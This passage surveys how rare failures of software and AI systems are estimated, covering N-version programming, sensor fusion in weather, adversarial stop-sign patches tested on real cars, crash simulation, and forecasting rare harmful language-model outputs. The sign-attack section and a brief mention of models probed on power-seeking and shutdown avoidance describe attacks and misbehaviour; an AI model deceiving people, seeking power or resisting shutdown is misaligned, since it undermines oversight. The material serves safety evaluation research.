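If its programs fail independently, such a system has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of failing in an hour at one input a second, although each program alone fails about once in 280 hours. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻².

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system and had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every version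 got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs, which they thought equivalent to about 20 years of use, and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with an expected count of less than one. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If those two programs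 had failed independently at their observed rates, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. Others accounted for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. Some faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them.

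Nearly all the criticism of the experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that students had written the programs casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that such a small problem left little room for different solutions. They also said that their own, more disciplined experiments had produced different results.

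In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the students also did their own testing. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs. The only UCLA experiment with a figure to compare had a failure rate of 27 percent, though its inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The experiment that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted identical faults without checking whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. Its specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less freedom than Knight and Leveson's had. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities, which developed its software in much the same way as the later UCLA team, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

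The reply is convincing on independence but less convincing on how large the effect would be in industry, since nobody had repeated the experiment with professional teams and large programs. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result depended on the problem they had chosen, and said it did not make voting useless. Averaged over groups of three programs, voting lowered the failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about 18-fold. If the programs had failed independently, with the same failure counts, voting would have lowered it more than 600-fold.

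Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 made no error on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different programming language or another company's agent did not prevent these shared failures. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

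Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful in practice. But one program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for single programs is 173, and based on the published counts, voting would lower this only to about 136. Voting works well against one bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that two programs in a group share. Eighteen of the programs shared a mistake on 419 inputs, so any group with at least two of them still gets those inputs wrong.

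### Why multiplying small probabilities misleads

The harm from a shared weakness is easy to calculate. Suppose a delivery drone has two obstacle detectors, each of which fails on one trip in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one trip in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's failures come from a weakness they share, so that this weakness disables both on one trip in 10,000. The rest of their failures are independent. The probability that both fail is then about

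0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001.

That is 100 times worse than one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the shared weakness, so making the detectors' separate failures rarer would hardly help.

The detectors need not contain the same fault. It is enough that the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose that fog affects one trip in 100, that each detector fails on a tenth of foggy trips and never in clear air, and that in fog the two fail independently of each other. Each detector still fails on one trip in 1,000 overall. Both fail on

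0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all trips, which is again one in 10,000. In a week of constant fog, it is one in 100. Knight and Leveson offered a similar explanation for their result, namely that some parts of any problem are harder than others and attract the same mistakes.

Some systems run two programs only to check that they agree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway installation that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different answers. This catches an error made by either program alone, but it also causes some unnecessary stops. If both programs give the same wrong answer, the signals stay green. Their paper also cites a report of shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe.

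For the strictest targets, engineers cannot establish by testing whether two programs fail independently. If a group of three is to fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹, every pair in it must fail together with a probability below 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli note that this is as small as the original target, so demonstrating it takes the same impossible amount of testing.

### Cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather

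Driverless cars often rely on a different form of redundancy, in which several types of sensor cover the same scene. Cameras record colour and texture but do not measure distance. Lidar measures distance precisely with laser pulses but returns only scattered points, with fewer from distant objects. Radar uses radio waves, which are less affected by bad weather than light is. A fusion program combines the signals to locate cars, pedestrians and other objects.

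Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, measured how one such program performs when a sensor deteriorates. They used recordings of city driving in Boston and Singapore. They blurred parts of the camera images, in patterns taken from real soiled cameras, to imitate a fogged or dirty lens. They also deleted lidar points at random, as many as 90 percent in one illustration, to imitate lidar signal loss in bad weather. They did not retrain the program on the damaged data. The table gives the program's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

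| Sensors in use | Undamaged | Camera obscured | Lidar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Combining the sensors made up for almost all the damage to the camera but only about half of the damage to the lidar. With the lidar damaged, the two sensors together scored 50.1, better than a damaged lidar or a clean camera alone but well below the 64.7 of an undamaged lidar. The program depended mainly on the lidar, so years of good service with muddy camera lenses would be poor evidence of how it would perform with an impaired lidar.

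The experiment also understates the difficulty of bad weather, because Kumar and colleagues degraded the two sensors separately, whereas real fog affects both at once. Besides removing lidar points at random, fog weakens the returning pulses and produces false echoes from the droplets. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reviews methods for cleaning up such data and concludes that their benefit is often limited when the lidar data is heavily corrupted, which is why it adds radar.

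Adding a sensor can also make detection worse. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to two existing programs that combined lidar and radar. They used K-Radar, a set of recordings from a car with all three sensors in real snow, rain and fog. In 9 of the 58 sequences, the weather hides everything from the camera, and in another 28 it hides part of the view. Adding the camera improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather detection improved little or got worse, because the programs treated streaks of rain and patches of snow on the lens as information about the road.

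An operator who tested mostly on dry roads would therefore see an improvement and adopt the change, even if the camera made detection worse in snow.

To remedy this, Park and colleagues estimate which parts of the image are reliable. They labelled whole images as clear or fully obscured and trained the program to compare the camera image at each point with the lidar and radar data there. The program also learned to recognise obscured patches in partly blocked images, and it gives them less weight. This raised the detection score by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. The same 58 sequences supplied both the training and the test data, so the gain has been shown only for kinds of weather the program was trained on. The 17,536 test samples are also far from independent, since thousands of them show the same few snowfalls.

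None of these scores is a probability of failure per demand. A car's detector gets many images of an obstacle as the car approaches, and missing it in one may not matter. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20 percent of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten consecutive images is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If a patch of snow on the lens causes the misses, it may hide the pedestrian in all ten images, and the chance of missing the pedestrian in all of them can be close to 20 percent. To convert a detection score into a collision risk, an assessor needs to know how errors persist over time, which an average over separate images does not show.

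Neither experiment isolated glare from a low sun, so their results do not show how much lidar and radar can compensate when glare impairs a camera.

### Predicting accuracy in new conditions

Nobody can test every sensor in every kind of weather. Developers would save a great deal of work if accuracy in familiar conditions predicted accuracy in new ones.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such a relation in more than 3,000 trained models, mostly for recognising images. They trained models of many designs on the same collection of images, then measured each model's accuracy on new test images similar to the training images and on images that differed in some way, such as the same test images with artificial fog. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that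 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1, and 97.7 percent becomes 2.

The models lay close to a straight line. *R*², a common measure of fit, is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation. It was 0.990 for artificial fog (across 790 models), 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years, and 0.881 for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Old and new designs fell on the same line, as did models with more or less training. Accuracy was usually lower in the new conditions, but by a predictable amount.

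The slope of the line strongly affects the predicted error rate of systems that rarely fail. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, the slope is 0.7. A model with 99 percent accuracy in familiar conditions has a probit of 2.33, which multiplied by 0.7 gives 1.63, or 94.8 percent accuracy in the new conditions. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy would reach 98.5 percent. A tenfold reduction in familiar errors therefore reduces errors in the new conditions only about 3.4-fold. If the same line held for a system with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, its error rate in the new conditions would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 13,000 times higher. The experiments give no evidence that the line extends that far.

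The slope and position of the line differ from one condition to another, so the method can't predict performance in a condition where no model has been tested. But a developer who has already tested 50 models in fog can predict how the 51st will perform there from its accuracy in clear air, which is useful when a company releases frequent updates.

The relation also has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs, *R*² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images. They found no clear line for models that look for tumours in tissue slides. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent.

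Their theoretical explanation describes a change in conditions as a weaker signal, a different amount of noise, and a shift of all the images in one random direction. An image has so many dimensions that a random direction is unlikely to coincide with any particular model's weakness, so all the models lose accuracy in a regular way. The proof requires the direction to be independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses it, the relation between accuracy in ordinary use and accuracy under attack can be far from a straight line, and two models that perform equally well in ordinary use can differ widely.

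Later studies found that the relation can reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed that on some real-world datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse in new conditions. Developers who then keep the model with the best score on familiar data will discard the one that does best in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced some reversals to noisy training data combined with irrelevant features of the input. A model can also learn a shortcut, such as recognising an animal by the daylight around it, which works on familiar images but fails at night.

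An overall average can hide such reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test collections for groups of images from a new setting on which models that were more accurate in the familiar setting tended to be less accurate. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation between the two accuracies across models was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a group of about 1,000 images, or 16 percent of the total. That group included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total.

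A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of models and checked the result on others. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of images and was near zero in groups of the most difficult images, so difficulty alone did not explain the reversals. The share of images affected varied widely. In a collection that tests models on sketches after training them on other kinds of picture, the largest group with a reversed correlation contained only 6 percent of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular collections show the straight line because they leave out the changes that would make shortcuts fail.

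The straight line therefore gives an operator reasonable evidence about an overall average in a condition similar to one already tested, but only weak evidence about a small group of cases within that condition, such as partly hidden pedestrians at night, which may matter most for safety.

### Attacks on traffic-sign recognition

Someone can make an image-recognition model misread a road sign by putting a carefully designed pattern on it, even if a human driver would have no trouble reading the sign. Researchers usually design these patterns using a model they can study, then test whether the patterns also fool other models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the recognition system of one commercial car in real driving conditions. It was unclear how far the result applied to other cars.

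Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from a car. They created each attack with two publicly available recognition models and tested the attacks on four recent car models from major brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, recognition model, sign and car. They tested each combination three times by driving the car at 5 mph in sunshine on the roof of a car park.

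The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked all three times in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on other models. The original results did not predict which attacks would work. One of the successful attacks had the lowest published success rate, 18.9 percent, while the attack with the highest, 89.8 percent, failed against every car.

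This is partly because most of the cars stored the signs they had detected. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Most earlier studies had tested whether an attack worked against the recognition model in most images, but a car with a memory needs to read the sign correctly only once. If a pattern hides the sign in 90 percent of images and the car gets ten independent chances to read it, the probability that the pattern hides the sign every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Some attacks had success rates of about 50 to 90 percent under the earlier measures, but Wang and colleagues calculated rates of 6.6 percent or less after accounting for memory.

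The same memory makes false signs more dangerous. An attacker has to make the car detect a false sign only once, because the car then keeps it in memory. If a false sign fools the car in 10 percent of images, it has a 65 percent chance of fooling the car at least once in ten independent images. Testing only attacks that hide real signs, which the memory protects against, would therefore make the car look more secure than it is.

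The 6.67 percent success rate is an average that gives equal weight to all 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method in the experiment. It doesn't measure how often cars on the road misread signs, because hardly anyone tampers with signs. It also doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed, because that depends on which cars, signs and methods attackers choose. Two of the six attacks worked against the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition, so an attacker who picked one at random would succeed a third of the time. An attacker who had tried all six in advance could use one that worked in every run.

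The experiment does not establish a worst case. Wang and colleagues designed the patterns without access to the cars' software, whereas a determined attacker might buy a car and spend months adapting a pattern to it. Signs might also be easier to hide from faster cars, which have less time to read them. With only three runs, the success rates are very uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate as high as 63 percent, the same limit as for the drone's three gusty trips, and one that worked every time could have a rate as low as 37 percent.

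The figure doesn't apply to attacks on other sensors. Wang and colleagues cite published work on jamming cameras, lidar and radar or feeding them false signals, but they tested only altered signs. A car whose camera system is unaffected by a printed pattern might still react to a false lidar echo.

Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer of the vulnerable car about the two successful attacks, so the car's current software may no longer be vulnerable to them.

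## Simulation and the search for rare failures

A road test covers only the situations that happen to arise, and nobody can stage fatal crashes. In a simulator, developers can run millions of traffic encounters, however dangerous. They do this for two purposes, to find failures so that engineers can repair them and to estimate how often failures will occur in service.

People often confuse finding failures with estimating how often they occur. A search program that causes 50 simulated crashes overnight does not show whether such crashes would happen every week or once in 5,000 years, like the rare faults in IBM's software. The method in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) picks tests that reveal many different kinds of failure and does not try to estimate an overall rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report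 failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real driving.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a driverless car crashes only when another driver cuts in sharply. A sharp cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in one out of 100 of them, so its crash probability is 10⁻⁶ per trip. (The numbers are invented.) Simulating ordinary trips would produce an average of one crash per million trips, and nearly all the computing time would go to trips without a sharp cut-in.

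Importance sampling makes the dangerous event common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Simulate 10,000 trips with a sharp cut-in on half of them. The 5,000 cut-ins produce about 50 crashes.
2. Give each crash a weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation. Here the weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
3. Add up the weights of the crashes and divide by the number of trips: 50 × 0.0002/10,000 = 10⁻⁶.

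Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce the same 50 crashes, 5,000 times as many. In general, if *f*(*x*) is the real probability of a trip *x* and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate from *n* simulated trips is

(1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *f*(*x*ᵢ)/*g*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I* is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

The real frequencies enter this formula only through the weights, so an operator cannot detect errors in the assumed values by running the simulation. If sharp cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 1,000, the true crash probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is ten times too low. An operator who learns the correct frequency can reweight the same 10,000 trips instead of running new ones. If an opponent could force a cut-in on every trip, each weight would be 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimate would rise to one crash in 100 trips.

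Reweighting does not help if the simulated cut-ins are unlike real ones. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that simulators can match overall traffic statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program meant to reduce this problem by looking up real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated drivers.

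The method also fails if the simulation leaves out a type of failure. Suppose one trip in 100,000 passes roadworks with missing lane markings, and the car crashes on half of those trips. This raises the true crash probability from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per trip, but if the simulator has no roadworks, the estimate stays at 10⁻⁶ however long the simulator runs. The estimate is guaranteed to be correct on average only if *g*(*x*) is above zero for every trip that could really occur and end in a crash.

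A value barely above zero is not much better. If the simulator produces such roadworks on one trip in ten million, a run of 10,000 trips has a 99.9 percent chance of containing none, and the estimate is again too low. If they appear once and the car crashes, that crash has a weight of 100 and adds 0.01 to the estimate, making it more than 1,600 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the simulation produces plenty of failures. A developer may therefore see 50 crashes and still miss most of the risk.

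### Searching for the likeliest failure

To use importance sampling, developers need some idea of which events are dangerous. Adaptive stress testing can look for them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) starts from a simulator in which chance affects the wind, sensor noise or the movements of other road users at each time step. An algorithm chooses these disturbances, rather than drawing them at random, and learns by trial and error to cause a failure through the most probable sequence it can find.

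The probability of a failure matters because almost any system will fail if the disturbances are unlikely enough. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and engineers learn very little from finding that this causes a crash. If disturbances are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A single gust with a one-in-1,000 chance is therefore a more likely cause of failure than three successive gusts with a one-in-20 chance each, which together have a one-in-8,000 chance.

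Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched for the most likely ways two or three aircraft could come dangerously close, and reported what they found to the developers. The algorithm required only control of the simulator's random numbers, so they could run it without information about how ACAS X worked.

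They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, using a second version of the search that looks for encounters where a new system fails but an older one does not. The same comparison would suit software updates like the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, if the simulator included school buses.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a system is safe. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an algorithm rewarded for probable disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. Developers usually avoid this by also rewarding it for getting closer to a failure, for example by reducing the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer used an algorithm that explores more systematically, and it found crashes without that extra reward where other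 learning methods had found none. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, found likelier failures than an earlier search method, so the failure that a search reports as most likely is only the most likely one its algorithm found.

The failure rate depends on every path to a crash, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. Suppose the most likely path has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a million other paths each have a probability of 10⁻¹². Together, the other paths have a probability of 10⁻⁶, a thousand times that of the most likely one.

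*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a second search method to commercial driving software, which failed far less often than the driver models researchers usually test. Both methods still found crashes. A statistical analysis reduced these crashes to a few underlying patterns, which caused collisions again in identical and similar situations. However, the searches could still fit one situation too closely or keep returning the same kind of failure.

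### Simulated traffic that creates dangerous encounters

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined a learned search with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real driving in Michigan. The simulated cars almost always behaved normally, but at selected moments a neural network set the probability that the most dangerously placed car would make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

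Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on this problem because most moments of driving contain no information about crashes. In a related task, Feng and colleagues discarded the 99.3 percent of time steps in which other cars' actions could make little difference. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not. To estimate crash rates, they penalised the network for crashes with large weights, since a few heavily weighted crashes make an estimate erratic.

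In one training set-up, the network generated its own data and learned to avoid crashes that were hard to evaluate, so the resulting crash rate was too low. Collecting the data under a constant rule that chose the hostile move 1 percent of the time corrected the problem.

In the basic test, a simulated driverless car travelled 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of runs in ordinary traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ of runs in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rate in trained traffic matched that in ordinary traffic within the test's precision. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but an average of 91,000 in trained traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For trips of 25 kilometres, the speed-up was about 940 times.

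This is good evidence that the weighting works, although the comparison is less exact than you might expect from the number of runs. At the measured rate, the 234 million ordinary runs would contain only about 37 crashes, so the reference figure is uncertain by about a third. The figures for individual types of crash are even less certain.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real Lincoln car with open-source driving software around two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. Their crash-rate estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They estimated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, a speed-up of more than 100,000 times. They did not run those millions of tests, so the track results lack the independent check that the simulation results had. The traffic was also simpler than in the simulation,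 because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university team. The simpler traffic probably explains much of the larger speed-up.

The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and located itself with high-precision satellite navigation, so the experiment tested its decisions but not its perception. A dirty lens, a false lidar echo or a jammed navigation signal could not cause a crash in these tests, and the method did not vary the weather. It could include such conditions, but someone would first have to collect data on how often they occur and how they affect the sensors.

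*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses a similar testing environment, in which a car's behaviour is a mixture of normal driving and dangerous moves. Including normal driving guards against mistakes about which moves are dangerous. If normal driving makes up a tenth of the mixture, no single decision can have a weight above 10. But the weights multiply over successive decisions, and the mixture cannot include behaviour missing from both parts.

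### How much scenario testing is enough

Many developers list types of scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and test specific versions with chosen speeds and distances, rather than trying to reproduce traffic as a whole. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this practice lacks a sound rule for when to stop. A team might stop once it has tested every type on its list, but that doesn't show how likely the car is to fail in the next scenario it meets.

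They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario. This is the same sum, Σ *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, with each type of scenario as a condition. Testing can then stop when the remaining risk is acceptable, provided the assessor knows how often each type occurs.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether testing chosen scenarios always reveals more important faults than random driving does. If a single fault makes a car fail in a share *q* of real scenarios, and engineers remove it as soon as it appears, the expected failure probability after *t* random scenarios is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. If testers instead divide *t* tests equally among *n* scenario types, and the fault affects only one type, where it appears in a share *d* of tests, the expected failure probability is *q*(1 − *d*)^(*t*/*n*).

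If a fault affects one of 100 scenario types, and each test of that type has a 1 percent chance of revealing it (*d* = 0.01), then 1,000 tests divided equally, ten per type, have a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault. A random sample of 1,000 scenarios from real driving has a 63 percent chance if the affected type makes up a tenth of driving, but only a 1 percent chance if it makes up one scenario in 1,000.

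In ordinary use, the rarer fault causes one failure in 100,000 scenarios. If the type of scenario that triggers it became the norm, the rate would rise to one in 100, so equal division is the better preparation for changed conditions.

Simulated tests also need evidence that the simulator gives the right answers. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which 500 scenarios on real roads produce 17 near misses (3.4 percent) and 2,000 in simulation produce 45 (2.25 percent). They require 95 percent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83 percent. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios, with 102 near misses, raises the confidence to 91 percent. An improved simulator that produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios just meets the requirement.

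A final run of 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator gives a near-miss rate between 2.69 and 2.98 percent, but this narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any rate from about 1.8 to 5 percent, and more simulation cannot narrow that range without other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

The check is also weak for rare failures. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator that never produces crashes will match them perfectly. Equal failure rates on the road and in simulation may also come from different failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest combining such comparisons with evidence about the simulator's physics and development. They add that a simulator that misses a real hazard is far more dangerous than one that produces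 a false one, but their test treats the two errors alike.

### Comparing scenario sets with real operation

An assessor can also compare the mix of scenarios in a test set with the mix in real driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide driving into 32 categories by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. They then calculate the total variation distance,

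*D* = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|,

where *s*ᵢ is a category's share of the test set and *p*ᵢ its share of real driving. *D* is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If *D* is 0.05, no group of categories differs in total share by more than five percentage points. Because nobody knows the real shares exactly, the method combines observations with a range of prior beliefs and reports a range for *D*.

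Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example with 1,600 invented scenarios that include extra bad weather, city roads and night driving, and *D* comes out between 0.0011 and 0.0045. Values this low, which would indicate an excellent match, are hard to reconcile with the inputs. Bad weather makes up 30 percent of driving in their prior but about 38 percent of the test set, and that difference alone implies a distance of at least 0.08 between the two. The calculation appears to use the test set's own counts as the observations of real driving, so it compares the set largely with itself. They do warn that test sets and estimates of real driving often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases that both share.

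Even a correctly measured distance is a poor measure of how well a test set covers rare conditions. If a test set omits a category that makes up one in 1,000 cases but otherwise matches real driving, *D* is only 0.001, yet an opponent could force that category on every trip. A set with many extra storms has a large *D* but may be what an assessor needs, since weights can correct the excess.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that even endless data collection may leave gaps if developers collect the data in the wrong way, for example by never driving the cars in storms.

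A scenario category usually contains infinitely many specific scenarios, so testers must also choose which of them to run. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) compares ways to measure whether a generated set is varied enough. *WM-Cov* (2026) examines newer simulators in which a generative model creates the surroundings as the car drives, and proposes checking the model's output before counting it as evidence. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, found that practitioners still had no reliable way to tell whether their scenarios were complete and realistic enough. One practitioner said that critical scenarios created by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic.

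### Forecasting failures from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested whether a small sample can predict a language model's failures at a much larger scale. Language models generate text in response to queries. A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries before release, after which users send it billions. In the main experiments, a model failed if it gave away information about making dangerous chemical or biological substances.

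A model can give different answers to the same query, so even a query it normally refuses has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Measuring that probability is more informative than recording a single refusal. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, *P*, for every query in the sample and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *P*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, explains why the upper end of many distributions follows such a line.

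Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. On the fitted line, the exponent moves a third of the way to zero each time the number of queries grows tenfold, from −6 at 100 queries to −4 at 1,000, −2.67 at 10,000 and −1.78 at 100,000. The forecast probability for the riskiest query in 100,000 is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7 percent. This would give a developer reason to act even if every answer in the test had been harmless.

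Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and used a small set to predict how risky the riskiest query in a large set would be. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes and models in the main test, the figure was 72 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler one.

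The forecasts were much closer in a second experiment, where models given different instructions answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, although answers to such questions may not show how a model would act in practice.

These results support extrapolation over two orders of magnitude when only the number of queries changes. In every experiment, the small and large sets came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues state both limits and leave forecasting under changed conditions to later work. They also explain why searching for failures cannot simply replace forecasting. A search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kinds of input.

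*SCARCE* (2026) explicitly includes the share of hostile users in its calculation. Developers can vary that share to see how much it changes the overall rate of safety violations, but they still need another source for the real share.

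## The public-road record of driverless cars

Simulated crash rates need checking against real traffic, and Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough to make that possible. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on its safety hub, a website where anyone can download the data. The hub lists 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag inflated. Waymo (2026) released these figures on 24 September, and they were still the newest in late November. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so it has probably added about 90 million since June.

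### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Raw crash counts are a poor measure of a growing fleet's safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles fell. But Waymo's rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers, because people leave many minor crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies have had to report almost every contact. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and official traffic estimates of mileage in the counties where its cars operate. It excludes freeways because it says it has driven too little on them for a comparison.

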